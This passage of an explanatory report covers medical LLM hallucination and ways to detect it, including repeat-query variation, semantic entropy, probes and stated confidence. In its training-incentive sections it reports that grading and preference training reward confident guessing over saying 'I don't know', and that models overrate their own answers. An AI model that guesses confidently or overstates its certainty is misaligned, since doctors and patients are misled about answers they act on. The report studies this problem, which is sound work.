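Other studies have found changes at least as large when people repeat a question. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* reports treatment advice for 107 patients with cancers of the liver, pancreas or bile ducts. On average, a repeat query produced a different recommendation from the first for 12.8% of patients with Gemini 3 Pro, 22.7% with GPT-5.2, 28.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30.2% with GPT-4o. *User Beware*, a 2026 case series on drug doses for patients with kidney impairment, found that the recommended daily maintenance dose varied between repeats by an average of 50% with OpenEvidence and 469% with ChatGPT. It covers only a few patient scenarios, but a dose that can change several-fold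 between repeats is a serious problem for patients who clear drugs slowly.

### Why wrong answers sound sure

Random sampling explains why a model's answers differ, but not why the wrong ones sound confident. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, mostly OpenAI researchers, trace the problem to both main stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur in almost every sentence, so the model learns them well. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not seen it often enough cannot work it out. The same is largely true of a dose that appears only in a single old case report.

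To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. They imagine a test set made up half of valid statements and half of plausible errors. Any language model can take this test if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off. They then prove that

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

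Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of test statements it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, so their ratio is small when there are many ways to be wrong. $\delta$ measures miscalibration at the cut-off. If both subtracted terms are negligible and a model misjudges 10% of the test statements, at least 20% of what it writes will be wrong. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, if 20% of those in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

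A model can avoid hallucinating despite the bound. If it replied "I don't know" to everything outside a fixed list of known answers, it would make no errors, but it would have a large $\delta$ because it would no longer match the text it learned from. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero. Reference books also state doses flatly and rarely contain statements like "I don't know". A model that imitates them will complete "the recommended dose is" with a number, in the same tone whether the probability is concentrated on one number or spread over ten.

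Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual grading discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, although its scoring guide suggests that an answer with minor hallucinations could still score higher.

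They propose putting a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points, which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 0.9 the deduction is 9 points. The embolism answer, at 0.6, would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points, so declining would be the better choice. A hospital could set a higher target for doses than for reading suggestions, although Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to real harm in general benchmarks.

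Preference training adds to the problem. In this stage, people or other models compare answers, and the LLM learns to write the kind they prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, the method behind much preference training. This may partly explain why the models that Bentegeac and colleagues studied, nearly all of which had gone through such training, were overconfident in their token probabilities. However, preference training also reduces some hallucinations, particularly common misconceptions that the model picked up from its training text.

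### Measuring how often models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that penalises wrong answers. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of questions on which a model guessed, counting only questions it did not answer correctly.

On one version of Artificial Analysis's results page, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score after the penalty for wrong answers, 44, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, answering 67% of questions correctly. It could have declined or guessed on the other third, and accuracy alone doesn't show which it did. If two models each answered 67 of 100 questions correctly, one with a hallucination rate of 60% would get about 20 of the other 33 wrong, while one with a rate of 10% would get about 3 wrong.

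A low hallucination rate is not enough to recommend a model, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. The lowest rate on the same results page was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

The test is general rather than clinical, and a model that declines to answer an obscure factual question may still guess at a dose when a doctor describes a case and asks for a plan. The rates can help a hospital decide which models to test first on its own questions.

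### How an early word steers the rest

The model predicts each token from all the text before it, including its own earlier tokens. Suppose that the software, sampling at $T = 1$, draws "pneumonia" for the breathless woman, which happens three times in ten. Medical writing usually follows a diagnosis with the reasons for it, so the model is then likely to mention her raised temperature, play down her swollen calf and recommend antibiotics. This can happen even if the model has learned nothing false about antibiotics, since they are the correct treatment for pneumonia.

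Kalai and colleagues list this effect, known as snowballing, among the causes of hallucination proposed in earlier research. Snowballing also makes averaged token probabilities misleading. Most of the tokens belong to the explanation, and their probabilities are high because the explanation fits the diagnosis, even when the diagnosis is wrong for the patient.

A model that reasons before it answers has a chance to correct itself. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counts letters reliably. Clinical reasoning has no such mechanical check at each step, and an early mistake can influence the reasoning that follows, just as a mistake in the answer can influence the text after it.

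### Invented details and narrowed diagnoses

A mistake in the question can also affect the answer. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) tested five models on 100 orthodontic questions at temperature zero. Forty-five of the questions deliberately included something that does not exist, such as a made-up bracket system or treatment protocol. A good answer would question whether it existed, and any detailed description of it had to be fabricated.

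Almost 90% of the 500 answers contained some kind of hallucination, but most of these were citations that Allaf and Ozcan could not verify. By their definition, 13% of answers were clinically consequential, mainly because the model described a nonexistent protocol at length without expressing any doubt. This rate ranged from 10% to 16% across the five models, with no statistically reliable difference between any two. Allaf and Ozcan chose the questions to provoke errors, so the 13% does not estimate how often orthodontists would encounter such answers. It may also be too low for this question set, because an answer with even one hedging phrase could not count as describing a fabricated protocol.

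False details can also come from the patient's record. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study in the February 2026 *Lancet Digital Health* that tested nine models with more than a million prompts. For some prompts, the researchers added one fabricated recommendation to a real hospital discharge summary. The models could repeat false claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes. A summary that repeats such a claim is at least faithful to the chart, but a treatment plan based on the claim could harm the patient.

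A model can invent a source even when nobody has planted false information. In two of the kidney cases, DeepSeek R1 advised against a class of blood-pressure drug for patients on dialysis and attributed the advice to an international guideline that contains no such recommendation. Yeh and colleagues had at first classed both answers as reasonable caution, so a careful tone can hide a fabrication as well as a confident one can.

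Models may also commit to one diagnosis too early. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (*JAMA Network Open*, April 2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 standard cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case went from a list of possible diagnoses, known as the differential diagnosis, through tests to a final diagnosis and treatment. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information. The models often failed more than 80% of the questions on differential diagnosis. Rao and colleagues conclude that clinicians keep uncertainty open and refine it, whereas LLMs "collapse prematurely onto single answers".

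The scoring exaggerates the gap between final and differential diagnosis. A differential question counted as failed unless the model included every correct option and no incorrect one. Someone with an independent 90% chance of judging each of eight options correctly would get the whole list right only 43% of the time. The study's regression analysis of accuracy puts the gap at about 21 percentage points, far less than the failure rates suggest. A list could also fail by being too long as well as too short, so the failure rate cannot show that the models were narrowing too soon. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off and did not test any clinicians on the same questions. Still, the order of difficulty was consistent across models. This matters because doctors most need to see the alternatives early, while they can still order a test to distinguish them.

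### Errors that vary and errors that recur

An unstable error appears in only some of a model's answers to the same question, while a systematic error appears every time. DeepSeek-V3 made a typical unstable error when Kalai and colleagues asked it for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. An outdated dose that a model learned from hundreds of documents is likely to be a systematic error.

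Repeating a question exposes errors that a model makes inconsistently. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the chance that five independent answers all contain it is $0.4^5$, or about 1%. If it gives that answer 99% of the time, the chance is about 95%, and a doctor who asked five times would become more confident in a mistake.

The balance between the two kinds of error varies greatly from model to model. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, researchers gave each of OpenAI's models the same 45 cases ten times.

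| Model | Wrong in all ten runs | Right in some runs, wrong in others |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 49% of cases | 11% |
| o4-mini-high | 9% | 44% |

The newer model gave wrong advice in every run for far fewer cases but inconsistent advice for far more, so repeating the question would flag many more of its doubtful cases. Another model, gpt-4.5-preview, was either right in all ten runs or wrong in all ten in each case, so repetition would have caught none of its errors.

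Stability is thus weak evidence of correctness. In the cancer study, Gemini 3 Pro changed its advice least often and GPT-4o most often, yet GPT-4o's advice matched the hospital specialist team's decision for 73% of patients and Gemini's for 67%. The difference is six patients, too few to rank the models, but there is no sign that the more stable model was better.

Temperature can also make one kind of error look like the other. Suppose the breathless woman really has pneumonia, to which the model gave a probability of 0.3. At $T = 1$ the model names the wrong disease in 70% of answers, and asking a few times would probably show that its answers vary. At $T = 0$ it answers "pulmonary embolism" every time. A hospital that sets the temperature to zero for consistency, then repeats questions to check for doubt, has removed most of the variation the check relies on. Methods such as semantic entropy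 therefore need a temperature above zero.

Asking a different model can catch some errors that repetition misses. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025) reports how six models responded when each was asked five times about each of four hospital decisions with no single correct answer, such as whether to transfuse a patient with borderline haemoglobin. The models often disagreed with one another and also changed their own recommendations. The researchers, writing for Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, advise clinicians to ask again or consult more than one model.

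The kidney cases show that consulting a second model can reveal uncertainty that the first model's answers don't. For patients on dialysis, GPT-5.4 withheld one class of drug in all nine cases, while Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in six. The guideline doesn't cover starting the drug in such patients, so neither model was clearly wrong, but a doctor who consulted only GPT-5.4 would have seen no sign that the question was open.

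A second model helps less when both have learned the same mistake or accept the same false premise. In the orthodontic study, the models tended to make clinically consequential errors on the same questions. This clustering by question was 0.83 on a scale where 1 means that the question alone determines whether an answer contains such an error, compared with 0.07 for hallucinations of any kind. The study's design partly explains the difference, because the scoring rules largely confined clinically consequential errors to questions with a planted falsehood.

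## Sampling several answers and comparing their meaning

A doctor could look for unstable errors by asking a chatbot the same question ten times and comparing the replies. Semantic entropy automates this check. Software samples several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the method in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published a fuller version, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, in *Nature* in 2024.

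Farquhar and colleagues call an unstable error a confabulation. When they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

### From ten answers to one number

The software first sends the same question to the model several times at a temperature above zero. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1. They also sampled one answer at 0.1, treated it as the model's best attempt, and marked it right or wrong.

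The software then groups the answers by entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers go in the same group only if each entails the other. "Massive pulmonary embolism" entails "pulmonary embolism" but isn't entailed by it, so a strict test puts them in separate groups. The software takes the answers one at a time, compares each with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.

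Another language model usually judges whether two answers mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers, and asked whether the first entailed the second. The prompt has to include the question because "PE" alone is not a claim, but as a reply to "What is the diagnosis?" it means the same as "The patient has a pulmonary embolism."

Next, the software estimates the probability of each group. With access to token probabilities, it adds up the probabilities of the sampled texts $s$ in group $C_i$ and divides by the total for all groups:

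$$P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} p(s \mid x)}{\sum_j \sum_{s \in C_j} p(s \mid x)}$$

Farquhar and colleagues use length-normalised probabilities here, although they concede that the practice has little theoretical justification. The semantic entropy is then

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x)\,\ln P(C_i \mid x)$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when all the answers fall into one group. With ten samples, it reaches its maximum of ln 10, or about 2.30, when each answer is in its own group.

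Farquhar and colleagues also give a discrete version for models whose token probabilities are unavailable. It estimates the probability of each group as the share of answers in it, $P(C_i \mid x) = n_i / M$, where $n_i$ is the number of answers in group $i$ and $M$ is the total number of answers. They found that this version performed about as well as the full one.

Suppose the doctor asks ten times why the woman with the hip replacement is breathless. Six answers give pulmonary embolism, three pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) and one pneumonia. The discrete semantic entropy is

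$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

If the six embolism answers used three different wordings, one appearing three times, one twice and one once, the entropy over exact wordings would be about 1.50. The extra 0.60 comes entirely from differences in wording.

*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) shows the same effect with a real model. In one set-up, Mistral Large diagnosed a case of ischaemic heart disease 500 times and produced three different strings. Their entropy was 1.145 bits (about 0.79 nats), but it fell to zero once the researchers mapped each string to its clinical category.

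Suppose the doctor asks for an anticoagulant dose and the model gives the same wrong dose ten times. All ten answers fall into one group with a probability of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the semantic entropy is zero. It would also be zero if the model gave the correct dose ten times.

Ten samples can also agree by chance. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time will give it in all ten samples about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$), so its answers may still vary even when the measured variation is zero.

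Semantic entropy performed better than earlier methods on general questions. Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions, including one from the life sciences, with answers about a sentence long. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without accounting for meaning.

### Counting how many answers agree

A simpler measure, sample consistency, is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. It is 0.6 in the breathlessness example. Sets of answers with similar entropy can differ noticeably in consistency. Ten answers split eight, one and one have an entropy of 0.64 nats and a consistency of 0.8, while ten split five and five have an entropy of 0.69 nats and a consistency of 0.5. A doctor deciding whether to act on the leading diagnosis would probably find consistency easier to use.

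Savage and colleagues tested agreement measures on the same open-ended exam questions, case reports and scenarios they used to test token probabilities. They asked each question 15 times and measured agreement in two ways. In the first, GPT-4 identified the most common answer and counted how many of the 15 matched it. In the second, a smaller model turned each answer into an embedding, and the researchers calculated how close the embeddings were to one another.

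The best agreement measure for each model had these AUROCs:

| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama2-70B | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Agreement beat both token probability and stated confidence in six of these eight comparisons. The exceptions were Llama3 on diagnosis, where stated confidence did better, and Llama2 on treatment, where token probability did better.

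Embeddings generally ranked answers slightly better than GPT-4's counts but were badly calibrated. Nearly all the similarity scores fell between 0.8 and 1.0, even though GPT-4, for example, answered only 32% of the case reports correctly. Savage and colleagues therefore recommend embeddings only to users who have enough marked cases to convert the scores, and recommend GPT-4's counts to everyone else.

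They also suggest why treatment was harder for most models. A patient often has one best treatment and several that are partly correct, so samples can disagree even when none is dangerous. Samples can also agree on a treatment that is acceptable but not the best.

### The obstetrics study

*Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy* (Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct clinical test of semantic entropy. The test used 1,670 questions from the membership exams of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, after excluding those that needed an image or could not take a short answer. The questions came from a private database, so GPT-4o is unlikely to have seen them in training. The researchers rewrote each question without its answer options and put it to GPT-4o ten times at a temperature of 1.

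GPT-4o also judged which answers meant the same. The software scored the result by checking whether the reference answer and the lowest-perplexity answer in the largest group of same-meaning answers entailed each other. By this standard, GPT-4o was right about half the time.

Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.78), against 0.62 (0.60 to 0.65) for perplexity. The discrete version, which hospitals can use with closed models, reached 0.75. Perplexity is a weak baseline, though. It also performed worse than the token probability of the answer letter in every model that Bentegeac and colleagues tested.

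*Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy*, the preprint of the study, breaks the results down:

| Questions | Accuracy | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part One exam, mostly factual | 58% | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Part Two exam, mostly clinical reasoning | 43% | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Answers under 15 characters | 88% | 0.88 | 0.82 |
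| Answers over 60 characters | 36% | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| All questions, temperature 0.2 | 51% | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Semantic entropy performed best in every row. Its figure for very short answers is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.00. The "long" answers may be no more than a sentence. At a temperature of 0.2, the discrete version fell further than the full one, to 0.67. The discrete version uses only the counts, which a low temperature makes more alike.

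Three specialists then examined 105 randomly chosen questions with their answers and groups. Judged against the specialists' marking, semantic entropy's AUROC rose to 0.97 (0.91 to 1.00), while perplexity's was 0.57, close to chance. Penny-Dimri and colleagues conclude that automated marking had understated how well semantic entropy works.

The 0.97 is probably too high. For semantic entropy, the specialists marked the meaning of the largest group, and for perplexity, they marked the single answer with the lowest perplexity. When all ten answers formed one group, that single answer belonged to it, so both should have received the same mark. Yet the specialists marked the group correct in 90% of these cases and the single answer correct in only 57%. Either some groups contained answers with different meanings, or the specialists applied two standards. Either way, 0.97 and 0.57 measure success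 at different tasks.

When all the sampled answers fell into one group, the specialists marked it correct in 90% of cases. When there were two groups, they marked the larger one correct in 11% of cases, and when there were more, they hardly ever marked the largest correct. The 90% figure is based on only 21 questions.

### When the grouping goes wrong

The specialists judged the grouping fully successful for only 30% of questions. Success required each group to have a distinct meaning shared by all its answers, so one misplaced answer out of ten counted as a failure. Even allowing for this strict standard, grouping that contains at least one mistake on 70% of questions is not reliable for medical text.

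Wrongly separating answers raises the entropy, while wrongly merging them lowers it, which is much worse for a patient. In the breathlessness example, if the judge separates two answers that read "PE" from four that read "pulmonary embolism", the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.28 and the doctor gets a stronger warning than the answers justify. Now suppose six answers recommend 5 mg of a drug once a day and four recommend 5 mg twice a day. The true entropy is 0.67, but if the judge overlooks the frequency and merges the two groups, the calculated entropy is zero.

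The AUROC can stay high despite many such mistakes because it depends only on order. If the model's right answers tend to produce fewer groups than its wrong ones, semantic entropy will rank them usefully even when the groups contain errors. A hospital should be more careful about showing the groups to doctors. A doctor who sees "6 of 10 answers: pulmonary embolism" may treat the list as a differential diagnosis, and the specialists found a fault in most such lists.

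How finely to divide meanings also depends on the question. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which their judge treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers about a launch date, which raised a false alarm. In medicine, "heart attack" and "ischaemic heart disease" may be close enough for a summary of past illnesses, but not for someone choosing treatment in an emergency department.

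### Eleven specialties and ten models

Testoni and Calixto avoided the need for a judge by grouping each model's ten samples by the letter of the exam option chosen. Their 1,810 questions covered eleven specialties, from cardiology to occupational therapy, and six types, such as diagnosis, treatment and procedures. The researchers reshuffled the options for each sample so that a model with a habit of choosing "A" would not look consistent. Grouping by letter is almost free of error, but the results only show how semantic entropy performs when the model is given a list of possible answers.

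In these conditions, this method had the best overall combination of discrimination and calibration, ahead of average token probability, G-NLL and stated confidence. It worked well for nearly all the models, and least well for Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B.

Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, had the highest AUROC in the main experiments, which used a temperature of 0.6. Testoni and Calixto repeated them at 1.0, with these results for four of the models:

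| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.868 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78% | 0.873 | 0.040 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 77% | 0.898 | 0.119 |
| s1.1-32B | 84% | 0.852 | 0.081 |

The smallest model no longer leads at this temperature, so its first place depends partly on the settings. At both temperatures, though, a model that is wrong on about half the questions can rank its own answers about as well as much larger models rank theirs. A plausible reason is that a small model makes many errors by guessing, and its guesses vary from sample to sample. A stronger model makes fewer such errors, so a larger share of its errors may be mistakes it repeats.

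Results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fit this explanation. They also show that the AUROC of semantic entropy varies widely by specialty, from 0.95 in clinical psychology to 0.50, or chance level, in speech and language pathology, where the model answered only 31% of questions correctly. The AUROC was 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in gastroenterology, although GPT-4.1's accuracy was nearly the same in both (89% and 90%). Some of this variation is noise, because each of the more common specialties had 145 questions and GPT-4.1 got only about 15 of them wrong.

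Performance also varied by question type, and most models did worst on questions about procedures and operations. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a model adapted to medicine, was the most accurate on them but had the worst calibration and discrimination. Semantic entropy was generally worse at separating right from wrong answers on the harder types of question, where a doctor would most want a warning.

### Answers that are always the same

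Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy cannot detect systematic errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and reported an AUROC of only 0.58. Wrong answers varied more than right ones (average entropy was 0.115 versus 0.060), but the difference was far too small to identify them.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found the same problem in four small models on general and medical questions. With Qwen3-4B on trivia, a large share of the answers, including both correct ones and hallucinations, had almost zero entropy. A cut-off cannot separate answers with the same score. With Ministral-8B on biomedical questions, entropy-based methods could not reduce the error rate among accepted answers to 15% without rejecting nearly every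 answer.

Exam questions with fixed options may leave especially little variation to measure. In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions*, five models each answered every question five times. DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer all five times on 94.6% of questions but got 46% of the questions on clinical examination wrong, so it probably repeated many of those wrong answers every time. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling*, which included the newer ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Flash, also found that 93% to 95% of single-choice answers stayed the same from one session to the next.

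In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 706 questions about medical images, 15 times each, and discarded the questions whose answers had high semantic entropy. Accuracy rose from 51.7% on all questions to 76.3% on the 334 that passed the stricter of two cut-offs. The filter removed about 262 wrong answers, but it also removed about 110 right ones and let 79 wrong ones through, at least one with an entropy of zero.

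Part of the gain came from keeping easy questions. The filter kept 114 of the 125 questions about which type of scan an image showed, but only 11 of the 125 questions about what was abnormal in the image. GPT-4o answered 4 of those 11 correctly.

The strict cut-off also allowed more disagreement between answers than its value of 0.3 suggests, because Wienholt and colleagues used base-10 logarithms. Their limit equals about 0.69 nats. If GPT-4o gave one diagnosis nine times and a different one six times, the entropy would be 0.29 and the question would pass. Anyone who borrows a cut-off from a published study needs to check the base of the logarithm and the number of samples.

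Agreement between samples is least reassuring when the model has little information about the patient. In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared 27 confidence methods on 583 cases revealed to the model in stages. The 13 methods based on agreement were unstable across the three sources of cases, which Ren and colleagues attribute partly to the uneven frequency of diseases in medical data. A model given only "cough and fever" may name the same common infection every time because the infection is common rather than because the findings support it well.

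### Paragraphs and lists

All these studies compare short answers, or long answers that end in one of a few options. Suppose ten fuller replies all recommend a CT scan and an anticoagulant, but differ in the dose and the advice on follow-up. No reply entails another, so a strict judge puts each in its own group, and the entropy is 2.30 nats, the same maximum as for ten replies with nothing in common. A lenient judge might put them all in one group and miss the disagreement about the dose.

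*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* handles partial overlap by letting answers belong together to a degree, instead of sorting them into all-or-nothing groups. This would place the ten replies somewhere between full agreement and none, but it would not show the doctor that they differ on the dose.

A different problem arises when each answer is a list of possible diagnoses. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) samples several lists for the same patient, pools all the diagnoses, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy of the pool. Cases with entropy above a set limit go to a supervising component for review. But if every list names the same three diagnoses, each group holds a third of the pool, and the entropy is as high as three groups allow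 even though the samples agree completely. A thorough differential diagnosis would therefore be sent for review more readily than a single premature guess.

### The price, and cheaper substitutes

Ten samples take about ten times as much computing as one. Grouping them adds 18 entailment checks if all ten answers match and up to 90 if they all differ. A hospital can generate the samples in parallel, so the delay grows less than the cost, but the grouping cannot finish until the slowest answer arrives. Savage and colleagues consider sampling a poor choice for urgent or very frequent tasks.

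*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal numbers to recognise questions that would produce high semantic entropy. Once trained, the probe needs only one run of the model rather than several sampled answers. But because it is trained to predict semantic entropy, it can't be expected to flag the wrong dose that the model repeats ten times.

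Phillips and colleagues trained a different probe to predict whether the answer would be correct. For Qwen3-4B on trivia questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.888, against 0.844 for semantic entropy, and it gave different scores to many answers that all had a semantic entropy of zero. For Llama-3.2-3B, semantic entropy did better, at 0.884 against 0.813 for the probe. Combining the two usually worked best, but on the hardest medical questions, adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help the system keep to a target error rate.

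Such a probe must be trained on answers that have already been marked, and it may not work on new kinds of question. When Farquhar and colleagues trained a similar classifier on one set of questions, it performed worse on another. Both types of probe also require access to the model's internals, so they can't be used on closed chatbots.

Reasoning models offer another signal that takes little compute, because their written reasoning, known as the reasoning trace, may show signs of difficulty. Testoni and Calixto counted the tokens, the questions the model posed to itself and the uses of "Wait" in traces from DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B. They fitted a simple formula to predict from these counts whether an answer was correct. They used 40% of the questions given to the models to fit the formula and the other 60% to test it.

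In the common specialties, the formula used a single answer per question and came close to semantic entropy on AUROC, ECE and Brier score. In the less common specialties, it still worked for DeepSeek but helped little with s1.1. Longer traces predicted errors in both models. The word "wait" predicted errors in DeepSeek but correct answers in s1.1, so a hospital would have to refit the formula for each model.

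Research outside medicine supports the link between length and error but also shows its limits. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark. The lengths of right and wrong traces overlapped too much for length alone to show whether a particular answer was wrong. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), output length had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93 on a set of maths problems, but these fell by 0.08 to 0.22 on questions outside the original domain. The AUROC of a formula fitted to exam questions could fall as much when doctors ask about their own patients.

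*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) follows how the model's uncertainty changes over the course of the trace, and found that these changes also predicted correctness in maths and logic. That method needs more than the visible text, while Testoni and Calixto's counts can be made from the trace alone. But even the trace is often unavailable. Testoni and Calixto could not test their formula on OpenAI's models, which did not show their reasoning, so they had to use sampling instead.

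## Confidence that the model states itself

Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is. Asking takes one extra line in the prompt and works with any closed chatbot, whereas sampling requires running the model ten or more times for every question. This makes stated confidence the easiest confidence signal for most hospitals to get.

### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to prompt the model for an answer and a confidence score together. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) told models that 100 meant complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options. Without such anchors, one model's 80 may mean something different from another's. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) instead asked for a percentage for every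 option, adding up to 100. This makes the model assign some confidence to the alternatives.

In a second pass, a new prompt shows the model the question and its finished answer, and asks it to rate its confidence in that answer. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) used this method, but its prompt asked for the answer's "uncertainty" on a scale where 100 meant definitely certain, so a model could have read the scale backwards. A variant called P(True) asks whether the answer is true or false. Ren and colleagues asked this several times and used the share of "true" replies as the confidence.

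*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that six open models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it significantly reduced this overconfidence. A hospital that has a model rate its answers in a second pass can make this change without retraining the model.

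Models also express confidence unasked, with hedging words such as "likely" or "cannot be excluded".

### Where the number comes from

A model generates a stated confidence of "90" the same way it generates any other token. This process does not use the token probabilities of the answer or measure how often the model would repeat it, so the model can default to the same number across different cases. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, a study of children's wrist X-rays, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images.

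A model's stated confidence can reflect an assessment of its answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of open models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B, as the models rated their own answers to trivia questions. They found that this assessment forms at the line break just after the answer, before the model has processed any request for a rating. When they copied the internal values at that position from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same.

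This assessment differs from token probability. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the internal numbers at the line break explained 38%. So the model generates the stated number as text, but bases it partly on a real evaluation of the answer. In this test, the stated number separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71.

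Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models for an answer and a confidence rating, then asked them separately whether to give that answer to a user or reply "I don't know". In four models without reasoning, stated confidence predicted this later decision clearly better than it predicted whether the answer was right. It predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. The same pattern appeared in four reasoning models. High stated confidence may therefore mainly mean that the model will stand by its answer, which is of limited use to a doctor who wants to know whether the answer is true.

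Both studies used general questions. On medical questions, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports one of the better results for stated confidence, an AUROC of 0.876 for the small model GPT-4.1-nano on 108 diagnostic questions. However, the model answered 93.5% of them correctly, so only about seven wrong answers went into that figure. The model was also underconfident, with an average stated confidence of 78%.

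### Nearly the same number for right and wrong answers

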